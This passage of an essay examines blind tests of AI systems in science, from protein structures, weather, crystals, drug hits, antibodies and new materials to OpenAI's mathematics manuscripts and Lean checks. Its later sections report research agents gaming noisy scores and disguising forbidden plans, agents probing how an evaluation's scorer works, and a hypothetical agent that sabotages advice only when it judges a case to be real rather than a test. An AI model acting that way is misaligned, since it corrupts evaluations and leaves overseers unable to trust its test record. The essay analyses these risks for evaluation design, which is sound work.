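The weather of 2018 was already public, so this test relied on the developers not having used that year's data to choose between versions of their network. Daily forecasting avoids this problem because the weather has not happened yet. ECMWF began running AI models alongside its physics-based model, and in February 2025 it made its own AI model, AIFS, operational. Forecasters can now check AIFS against the real weather every day, all over the world. A weather pattern can last a week or more, so a year provides fewer than 365 independent tests, but still far more than a round of CASP. The trial period was also safe because forecasters could keep using the physics-based model.

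A common score is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( Σ w_i (f_i − a_i)² / Σ w_i )

Here f_i is the forecast at grid point i, a_i is the weather that occurred there, and w_i is the area the point represents. Anyone can calculate the score without knowing whether physics or a neural network produced the forecast. But the score favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 units at one of two places, and a forecaster doesn't know which. If she picks the wrong place, the squared errors add up to 20² + 20² = 800. If she predicts a drop of 10 units at both, the total is only 10² + 10² = 200, although neither place will have the weather she predicted. A network that learns to minimise squared error therefore tends to blur storms at long range, and forecasters need other scores to detect the blurring.

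The reference used to score weather forecasts is not fully independent either. Nobody measures the weather at every grid point, so forecasters fill the gaps by combining observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. Readings from individual weather stations and balloons provide a separate check. They also let other people compare ECMWF's forecasts with their own instruments, which matters because ECMWF builds some of the models it evaluates.

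The main weakness of AI weather models is unprecedented weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet. The retrained model could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. A version trained without the strong storms from only one ocean basin did better in that basin, so it could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's physics-based model still forecast record heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models.

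This problem barely changes average scores. If one forecast in a thousand is for a record-breaking event and its error doubles, the average error rises by about 0.1%. Yet people depend most on these forecasts, and by definition there are few past cases to test them on.

### Crystals of small molecules

A drug molecule can often form several different crystal structures, called polymorphs, which may dissolve at different rates. In 1998 Abbott had to withdraw capsules of its HIV drug ritonavir because a less soluble polymorph had unexpectedly appeared. Drug companies therefore want to know in advance which crystals a molecule can form.

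The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which maintains the main archive of such crystals, has organised blind tests since 1999. Chemists provide crystal structures they have not published. Entrants receive little more than a diagram of the molecule and submit a ranked list of possible crystal structures. Software then compares each prediction with the real crystal by overlaying a cluster of molecules from one on the corresponding cluster from the other.

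These tests meet most of the conditions but have very few cases. In the fourth test, Neumann, Leusen and Kendrick ranked the correct structure first for all four targets (*A Major Advance in Crystal Structure Prediction*, 2008), a striking result in a field with a poor record. But a method with a true success rate of 47% would get all four right about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the test could not show that the method was dependable.

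The seventh test had seven targets, ranging from a small agricultural chemical to a very flexible drug candidate. Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* that many methods found the known crystals of the agricultural chemical, but few succeeded with the more complicated targets. Seven molecules this different from each other are too few to show how often a method succeeds on flexible drugs in general.

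Predictions are also hard to call wrong, because a predicted crystal that matches no measured one may be a polymorph that nobody has made yet. Before 1998, a correct prediction of ritonavir's second polymorph would have looked like a mistake.

### Drug candidates

Chemists looking for a new drug usually start with a hit, a compound that binds, even if only weakly, to the protein they want to affect. CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) tests whether computers can find hits. Entrants predict which compounds will bind. The organisers don't know the answers in advance, so they buy those compounds and laboratories test them.

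CACHE is more secure than CASP because the measurements are made only after the predictions are submitted, so they can't leak beforehand. *CACHE Challenge #1*, by Li, Ackloo and colleagues, contrasts this with earlier drug-design contests, whose organisers already had the data. However, testing each prediction requires a purchase and an experiment.

The first challenge concerned part of LRRK2, the protein most often mutated in inherited Parkinson's disease. No compound was known to bind to this part. Each of 23 teams chose up to 100 compounds from commercial catalogues, 1,955 in all. The laboratory fixed the protein to a surface and measured how strongly each compound stuck to it. Chemists express the strength as a dissociation constant, K_D. At a concentration c, the share of protein molecules with a compound attached is

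share = c / (c + K_D)

so a lower K_D means tighter binding. Only 73 compounds, or 3.7%, had a K_D below 150 micromolar (μM). The teams that had found them could then choose up to 50 similar compounds each, to check that a hit was not a fluke of one sample.

Seven groups of related compounds passed a second kind of binding test, with K_D values from 18 to 140 μM. CACHE describes the outcome as "All hits are weak." At a concentration of 1 μM, a compound with a K_D of 18 μM occupies about 5% of the protein, while one with a K_D of 18 nanomolar, a thousand times lower, would occupy 98%. Still, SGC, the research consortium that confirmed the hits, describes them as the first molecules reported with this type of activity.

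The teams are hard to compare because hits are rare. The laboratory tested an average of 85 compounds per team. If every team had the same true success rate of 3.7%, about one in ten would still get six or more initial hits by luck, and about one in 25 would get none. CACHE also cannot show how many good compounds the teams overlooked, because the laboratory tests only the compounds they choose. In CASP, by contrast, all entrants predict the same proteins.

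In the third challenge, the organisers asked for new kinds of compound that bind to Mac1, a coronavirus protein domain for which chemists had already published many binders. Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *CACHE Challenge #3*, report that over 85% of the 1,739 compounds were chemically novel. In the first round, the laboratory confirmed that 28 compounds bind to Mac1. Of these, 27 mimicked adenine, part of the molecule that Mac1 naturally binds, as the best published binders did. The results don't show whether the catalogue lacked good alternatives or the methods missed them.

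The third challenge also shows that whether a compound counts as binding can depend on the test used. The researchers soaked crystals of Mac1 in all 1,739 compounds and saw 44 attached to the protein. Only 22 of these had already shown clear binding in the surface test. Herasymenko and colleagues suggest that the rest bind too weakly for the other methods to detect. An entrant's score therefore depends partly on which instrument the organisers trust most, though none of the instruments depends on the entrant's software.

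Few developers of drug-design software submit to such tests. *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*, a 2026 review, says that most of the methods it covers have been evaluated only by computer. One exception is SMILES-RNN, whose developers used it to design compounds for the A2A receptor. Eight of the nine they made were active. That is a far better rate than in CACHE, but chemists already knew many molecules that bind to A2A, and a paper about nine failed compounds might never have been published. A chemist working on a protein with no known binder can more reasonably expect results like those for LRRK2.

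### Antibodies

Many companies claim that their AI can design or improve antibodies, but most of the evidence comes from studies of old data that outsiders cannot inspect. In *AIntibody* (2024), Erasmus, Spector and colleagues announced a contest, modeled on CASP, that would test such claims with new experiments.

The organisers set three tasks, all involving antibodies against the part of the coronavirus's spike protein that attaches to human cells. In one, entrants received sequences from the first half of a laboratory procedure for strengthening an antibody, and had to design antibodies as good as those the second half had produced. In another, they had to find the strongest binders among thousands of sequences, and in the third, they had to design antibodies that were not in the data. Entrants had 14 days, which left no time to test their ideas in a laboratory before submitting them.

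One company then makes the antibodies and passes them on under coded labels. Others measure how tightly the antibodies bind and whether they have the properties a drug needs, such as stability when heated. An antibody must do well on at least three of five tests of these properties to pass. This requirement prevents entrants from scoring well with an antibody that binds tightly but would be useless as a drug.

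The organisers could take up to 1,000 antibodies, but all had to be against a single target, part of one of the most studied proteins in the world. Erasmus and colleagues chose it to give AI the best possible chance, so success would not show that a method works on a protein with few known antibodies. The organisers also planned to publish the results without naming the entrants. This probably persuades more companies to take part, but customers cannot use the results to decide which company's system to trust.

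A contest in 2025 concentrated on the drug-like properties. As van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues report in *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes*, 113 teams used public measurements of 246 antibodies to predict five properties of 80 others, whose measurements the organisers had kept secret. The score was Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an antibody's predicted and measured rank and n is the number of antibodies. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. The best entry for hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water, scored 0.708. The best scores for the other four properties were between 0.31 and 0.39.

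Even those low scores may be partly due to luck. Scores for random rankings of 80 antibodies have a standard deviation of about 1/√79, or 0.11, and the best of 113 random rankings would score about 0.29 on average. The winning score for titre, the amount of antibody that cells produce, was 0.310. The real entries were not independent, and some teams may have skipped this property, so the top score from luck alone would probably have been somewhat below 0.29. Still, the result is weak evidence that anyone can predict titre, whereas luck cannot explain the score of 0.708 for hydrophobicity.

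Testing on hidden antibodies was worthwhile because scores on the public data were a poor guide to the final results for both titre and heat stability. Before the final test, teams could estimate their accuracy by cross-validation, in which they trained on four fifths of the public data, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. Although the organisers kept very similar antibodies together so that a network could not be tested on near-copies of its training examples, the best cross-validation score for titre was 0.640, more than double the best score on the hidden antibodies. For heat stability, the winning entry scored 0.140 in cross-validation and 0.392 on the hidden antibodies.

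Ginkgo, the company that ran the contest, also made the measurements and supplied the training data. Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that the field needs larger, standardised datasets, which Ginkgo produces. This conclusion may well be right, but it would be more convincing from an organiser without a commercial interest in it. Ginkgo has since released the hidden measurements so that others can check the scores.

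### A dispute over new materials

In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab appeared to show that AI could discover materials on its own. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted.

Calculations had suggested which compounds should be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. A neural network used the X-ray pattern to identify the compounds in the product. If the product contained too little of the intended compound, the system tried another recipe.

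In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's published X-ray patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was to the calculations' assumption that two similar metals in a compound each occupy their own set of positions in the crystal, in a regular order. In many real materials the two metals share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew many such disordered mixtures. A regular arrangement usually produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, so there is no good reason to claim one without those peaks. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials.

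Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that a human expert could analyse the patterns more carefully. This is a fair defence of the robots' work, since they did make the powders, but it does not show that the compounds were new.

In CASP, a laboratory that had never seen the prediction determined the structure. At the A-Lab, the same project chose the compound, made it, and decided from the X-ray pattern whether it had succeeded. There was no independent answer to check against, and the two sides disagreed about what the measurements meant. Unlike with a CASP result, outsiders had to settle how to read each pattern before they could take the figure of 41 out of 58 as a success rate.

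The A-Lab team could have run a partly blind test by sending coded samples of its powders, along with some known materials as controls, to crystallographers who did not know what the lab had intended to make. This would have taken time, but far less than a public dispute. The team did publish its X-ray patterns. Without them, critics could have done little more than express doubt.

### What it costs to keep a test going

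Every blind test needs a continuing supply of answers, and usually someone other than the organizers has to pay for them. According to CASP, laboratories provided 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round. For the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 101 targets from 56 groups in 15 countries. In return, the laboratories see the predictions early and are invited to co-author a paper.

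The supply of targets becomes harder to maintain as predictions improve. CASP now focuses on problems that deep learning has not solved, and says this makes good targets harder to find. Faster experiments also leave less time for prediction. Because laboratories can now obtain some RNA structures quickly, CASP gave entrants only two days for most of the RNA targets in the first week of the 2026 round.

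Organisers who depend on donated data have to take the cases they are given. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures but rarely have a reason to share them, so the data from Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia in 2024 were very welcome. However, Gilson and colleagues list 229 protein–ligand pairs whose structures entrants had to predict, and 189 of them involved a single enzyme, autotaxin. A method that happened to suit autotaxin would have done well overall.

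Many contests have not lasted. D3R ran blind tests of drug-design methods for some years, but Gilson and colleagues now describe it and two similar series as "at best, in abeyance". Erasmus and colleagues note that the earlier contests for predicting antibody structures have not run since 2014. They planned their own contest without funding and asked entrants to pay $120 per antibody, or $120,000 for the maximum of 1,000.

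CASP nearly ended in 2025. Its main support was a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid $638,990 in the 2023 fiscal year (NIH grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*). If funding in other years was similar, this is about $13,000 for each target in the 2024 round, not counting the cost of the experiments. The grant period ended on 31 May 2025. The organisers had applied for a renewal in 2024, but according to news reports in July 2025, NIH had not told them whether it would grant one. The University of California, Davis, was providing emergency money until 8 August and had told the two researchers who run the programme that their jobs would end.

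On 19 July 2025, CASP's *Message Board* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind had made "a one-time unrestricted gift" to help CASP until its organisers found longer-term funding. John Moult, CASP's co-founder, told the news site STAT that the money would last about 12 months. Nobody disclosed the amount.

DeepMind had won the contest in 2018 and 2020, and many of the systems that CASP now tests are versions of AlphaFold. There is no sign that the gift influenced the organisers. DeepMind has not entered since 2020, assessors still do not know whose predictions they are scoring, and the organisers later asked for targets that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong. But a test that relies on money from a company whose products it measures is less independent than a publicly funded one, even if everyone behaves well. The organisers might hesitate to publish a damaging result if they were hoping for a second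 gift. A company's priorities can also change, and Scientific American reported in 2026 that the AlphaFold team had broken up.

Blind tests cost little compared with what people spend on the systems or on the decisions that depend on them. *Targeting the RNA-Binding Site of SARS-CoV‑2 NSP13 by FRASE-bot*, which describes one entry in CACHE's second challenge, argues that the quality of the data justifies the expense. Its researchers had done well in the contest, which gave them some reason to favour blind testing, but the Ginkgo results support their view. Without the 80 hidden antibodies, teams would have believed they could predict titre twice as well as they can.

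The table below compares how far each field meets the eight conditions.

| Condition | Protein structures (CASP) | Weather | Small-molecule crystals | Drug candidates (CACHE) | Antibodies (AIntibody, Ginkgo) | New materials (A-Lab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answer | Yes, with occasional errors | Mostly; gaps filled by a physics-based model | Yes, but unmade polymorphs may exist | Yes, but methods can disagree | Yes | No |
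| Arrives within months | Yes | Within days | Yes | Slower; two rounds of experiments | Yes | Measurement yes, agreement no |
| Hidden until the deadline | Yes | Yes; it does not exist yet | Yes | Yes; it does not exist yet | Yes | No |
| Many comparable cases | About 100 per round | Yes, except for records | No; seven in the latest test | Many compounds, one protein at a time | Up to 1,000 antibodies, one target (AIntibody); 80 hidden antibodies (Ginkgo) | 58 attempts |
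| Agreed score | Yes | Yes, but some scores reward blurring | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Little harm from errors | Yes | Yes, alongside older models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resembles later use | Mostly, until the 2026 round | Yes, except for records | Partly | Yes, for similar proteins | Partly | Yes |
| Neutral organiser | Yes, but with a gift from a past entrant | Partly; ECMWF also builds models | Yes | Yes | Partly; companies play a large role | No |

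## AI research that has no hidden answer to be scored against

A contest like CASP needs somebody who already has the right answer or can soon measure it. Much research, such as a new theorem or a new paper, has no such answer to be compared with. AI systems produced a good deal of this kind of work in 2026. People could check some of it with proof software, laboratory experiments, benchmarks or expert reading, but they had no timely way to check the rest.

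### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

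Many of the proofs also have a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. AlphaFold's predictions never had a check like this. Because Lean checks the steps of the proof itself, nobody has to understand the model or trust its track record. A theorem that passes is just as certain if the model failed 1,000 times first.

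Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had a version in Lean, which a computer can check. Human readers have to check the rest. Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure covers only faults noticed on the first day.

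Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Mathematicians could estimate the error rate as CASP did, by checking a fair sample. If experts read 60 of the unformalised papers, chosen at random, and found no fatal error, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about 5%. The Lean-checked results cannot replace that sample, because people may have formalised the easier proofs first, and a wrong proof cannot join the set until somebody repairs it. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge how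 often the model writes a convincing but wrong proof, though it would not affect the Lean-checked theorems.

Even when a hidden answer exists, it is less useful in mathematics than in structural biology. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost nothing in common, so software cannot score one by its distance from the other. In February 2026 OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems contributed by mathematicians who had already solved them, some after the questions had been open for years. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

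### What a Lean check leaves out

Lean checks only what is written in Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI said they can, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the paper and the Lean proof do not match.

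They explain the danger with a school-level example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, and it is true, because

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

The polynomial p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) is never negative when x ≥ −1, because neither the square nor x + 1 is negative there. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a false proof that used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 these give −1, while p(0) is 1. The researchers asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof would have thought the original argument was sound.

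In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of a function by using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the final theorem, but that the written proof still needs ordinary review. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of Bastounis's two colleagues, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

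People also have to check that the Lean statement means what they intend. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about every even number greater than 2 but types "even prime" instead of "even number". No even prime is greater than 2, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about such numbers.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. CASP could score AlphaFold2's predictions even though DeepMind kept the method secret for months. But people check a theorem by checking its proof, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's result while the proof is private.

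A correct proof may also be of little use to the people who wanted it. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians, unlike biologists with a protein structure, often want a proof for its ideas, and they can't reuse ideas they can't follow.

### Laboratory confirmation

Anthropic had two of its Claude models design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs succeeded across 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt.

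This is the closest of the 2026 cases to AlphaFold. A measurement can show that a design binds without anyone knowing why Claude chose that sequence, much as X-ray data confirmed AlphaFold2's model of the receptor Af1503. The record is a weaker guide to the next target, because success rates ranged from 0% to 90% across targets. If every target had a rate of 20%, a biologist who ordered 20 designs would have about a 1% chance of getting no binder (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). But if her target were like one with a 0% success rate, she would probably get none however many she ordered.

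Most of the targets are extensively studied and common in protein-design benchmarks, so the models may have learned from published binders. Two targets were new, and results on those are better evidence of what the models can do without such examples.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Experiments can establish what the enzymes do, but not who had the idea. If Claude received the group's findings, the discovery is just as real, but it is weaker evidence that Claude could make another discovery alone.

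CASP largely avoids such disputes because everyone knows what the entrants receive. A laboratory that works with an AI system for months would need to keep a dated record, from the start, of everything it gave the system.

### A measured objective

Researchers can sometimes turn a goal into a score and let an AI system look for ways to raise it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. They picked ten faults that existing benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried each one on a small language model for about half an hour. The agents then looked at the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

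Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark b, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

They then took the geometric mean of the fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.6 on another and none on the third has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore gained nothing by improving only the easiest benchmarks.

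For each fault, the researchers hid another benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. They also used the hidden benchmarks to choose which method to study further, so they needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used simulated conversations that try to provoke bad behaviour, and the chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison.

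Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

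The best of many noisy scores is also too high on average. If a score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs of an unchanged model will be about 3 points above its true value. Some agents exploited this by submitting the same model again in the hope of a higher score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers' monitoring flagged as cheating, out of 1,601 proposed (2.4%). In other flagged cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitoring relied on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and may have missed some cheating.

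AlphaFold's history supports using hidden tests here, and a method that passes one can earn some trust before anyone explains why it works. But CASP's GDT_TS score measures nearly what biologists want to know, while a deception benchmark only records a model's answers in some artificial situations, and people have to hope that the model behaves similarly elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks proxies, and note that agents have no score to improve for a fault that nobody can yet measure.

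### Expert judgement alone

Open-ended research may have no score. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in tabular data that a model may not handle well. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

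They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had searched the literature, repaired software and run hundreds of experiments with very little help, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the researchers repeated one of their own tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

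The agents could not look up the original findings, because the papers reporting them were unpublished. But those findings were not an answer key, since a different approach to the question might have been just as good, so the reviewers had to use their judgement. They knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, whereas CASP's assessors see only group numbers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but think the AI's papers were too poor for it to matter much. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail.

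Anonymous peer review would remove some of this bias but add other problems. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones, whereas CASP's ranking penalised entrants for the targets they skipped.

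During the project, the agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. This doesn't establish that it had good judgement, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well on two bad papers. A proper test would have to include some good papers. CASP's coronavirus exercise had the same problem with ORF8, where the raters had no good model to find.

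The AlphaFold example is of little help in evaluating research that has no hidden answer, because biologists had measurements to compare AlphaFold's answers with. Experts evaluating this kind of research have to decide what a good answer is as they read.

### Outcomes that come late, once or never

The consequences of some work can be observed only when it is too late for the observation to help. Suppose an AI system proposes an alignment theory that implies a certain training method will keep AI systems honest even after they become far more capable than their supervisors. Researchers can test the method on present systems, but the theory's main claim is about later ones, and the first clear evidence against it might be an irreversible disaster.

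Advice on an irreversible decision raises a similar problem. A government might ask an AI system whether to release a genetically altered mosquito that will spread through the wild population. If the government follows the advice, it will never learn what the other choice would have led to. One good outcome is also very weak evidence that the system's advice is reliable. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

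*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the risk that alignment research done by AI agents will look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. People would then be confident that they had aligned the next system when they had not. This could happen even if every agent was honest, because much of the work consists of judgements that are hard to supervise. Agents might also sabotage the research or fail to find a solution, though if they failed, people would know that they still had a problem.

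People can still test parts of such work. A theory about future AI systems may imply something surprising about present ones, and an AI advising on whether to release mosquitoes can predict the result of a trial in a closed cage. Correct predictions would be a reason to take its advice more seriously. But the decision also depends on what would happen outside the cage, and AlphaFold's record doesn't show how well success inside the cage would carry over. AlphaFold's users could keep comparing its predictions with new structures, and a wrong prediction seldom did irreversible harm.

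Kirgis and colleagues write that they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on raising well-defined scores. A contest like CASP is suited only to the second kind of work.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

If people can check research more easily than they can produce it, they can supervise systems that are better researchers than they are. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that checking is usually easier. Reviewing a paper takes much less time than doing the research, and a customer who could never build a phone can still tell which of two phones is better.

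John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is in general easier than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Wentworth has also argued that people who do not understand a problem cannot safely hand it to someone else, because they cannot tell a good solution from a bad one.

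Whether a protein structure prediction is easier to check than to make depends on whether a laboratory has solved the structure. Software can score a prediction against a measured structure in moments, although for decades nobody could make a good prediction. In the coronavirus exercise, where raters had no measured structure to compare against, nearly all of them overlooked DeepMind's better models.

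In mathematics, Lean can mechanically check a finished formal proof. But Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean without changing its meaning is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs stop. This result concerns the worst cases, and a particular paper may be much easier to translate. When they asked a chatbot about the suspect Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the mismatch in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma to examine, and a reader who trusted the Lean proof would have had no reason to ask.

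The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between judging a system's output and judging the process that produced it. Judging output includes deciding whether an argument holds up, as well as checking outcomes. He expects judging output to be hardest for conceptual work, which people can't settle by experiment or formal proof. They may then have to rely more on how the system was trained, how it behaves on work they can check, and what they can learn about its internal workings.

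AlphaFold is a strong example of successfully judging an AI by its output. It is no evidence that judging an AI by its process could work when the output is hard to judge, because biologists had learned very little from AlphaFold2's internal workings when they accepted its predictions.

A 2021 report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center describes a case in which even correct predictions are misleading. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system correctly predicts that the camera will show the picture, so a person who checks its predictions against the camera will find no mistake. The system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond has gone. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the report's name for the problem of training the system to report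 that information instead of what a person watching the camera would believe.

CASP had a mild version of this problem when the reference structure for target T1029 was faulty, but researchers could go back to the original spectra. In the vault, somebody has tampered with what the camera records, so more comparisons with its footage would not help.

### Systems that can recognise a test

CASP's rules hide the answers from entrants, but not the fact that they are in a contest. This made no difference with AlphaFold2, because the program did the same kind of calculation whether a request came from CASP or from a biologist. It had no way to do well in the contest and badly afterwards. DeepMind's staff did know they were in a contest, but anyone could later run the released program and see how it performed.

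An agent built on a language model may be able to tell from its instructions that somebody is testing it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents under test had looked for information about how the evaluation's scorer worked.

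If a system behaves differently when tested, its test record does not reliably predict its later behaviour. Suppose an agent sabotages its advice in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never in cases it recognises as tests, and that it fails to recognise 1% of tests. It will then sabotage 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the tests. A thousand tests would reveal no sabotage about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and the 3/n rule would then put the failure rate below 0.3%, although the rate in real use would be 10%. More tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 0.1% rate more precise.

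An AI system's motives matter most when people extrapolate from its record, and much less when they check every output before relying on it. A theorem that Lean accepts is true even if the model that proved it was trying to deceive someone, provided people have read the statement carefully and Lean has no bug. Similarly, a binder that sticks to its target in the laboratory does so whatever the motives of the model that designed it.

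When checking all of a system's real work is impractical, people can check a random sample after the system delivers it. Because they choose the sample only then, the system cannot predict which pieces will be checked. This works only if someone can obtain the right answers before bad advice causes serious harm.

None of this shows that present research agents are pursuing hidden plans. Chen and colleagues write that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. Both groups read the agents' logs, which provide evidence that scores alone do not. But a more capable system might leave less evidence in its logs, and it would then be hard to tell whether it was hiding something.

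### An invented example: a theory of battery ageing

Suppose an AI system proposes a theory of why rechargeable batteries wear out. The theory centres on a quantity the system calls "latch", which corresponds to nothing battery chemists recognise. Latch increases when a cell charges fast and decreases when the cell rests half charged. The system also supplies a program that calculates latch from a cell's voltage during its first 100 charging cycles. The chemists cannot follow the theory, but they want to know whether to use it.

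They can begin with a claim that has a number in it. A battery cell loses capacity as people use it, and the chemists count it as worn out when it has lost 20%. A simple existing rule makes the loss grow with the square root of the number of cycles n:

loss = k√n

A cell that has lost 4% after 100 cycles has k = 0.4, so by this rule it will reach 20% after 2,500 cycles. The program's new theory predicts that fast-charged cells of this type will reach 20% after only 1,400 cycles, when the old rule gives a loss of 15%. At ten cycles a day, a test to distinguish the two predictions would take 140 days.

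An outside laboratory buys 60 cells from several makers, so that one odd batch cannot decide the result, and runs each for 100 cycles. The program then predicts every cell's lifetime, and a third party stores the predictions before the laboratory continues the test. The chemists also enter the square-root rule and an ordinary statistical model they fitted to records of older cells. Everyone agrees in advance on how to score the predictions, for example by the average percentage error in the number of cycles.

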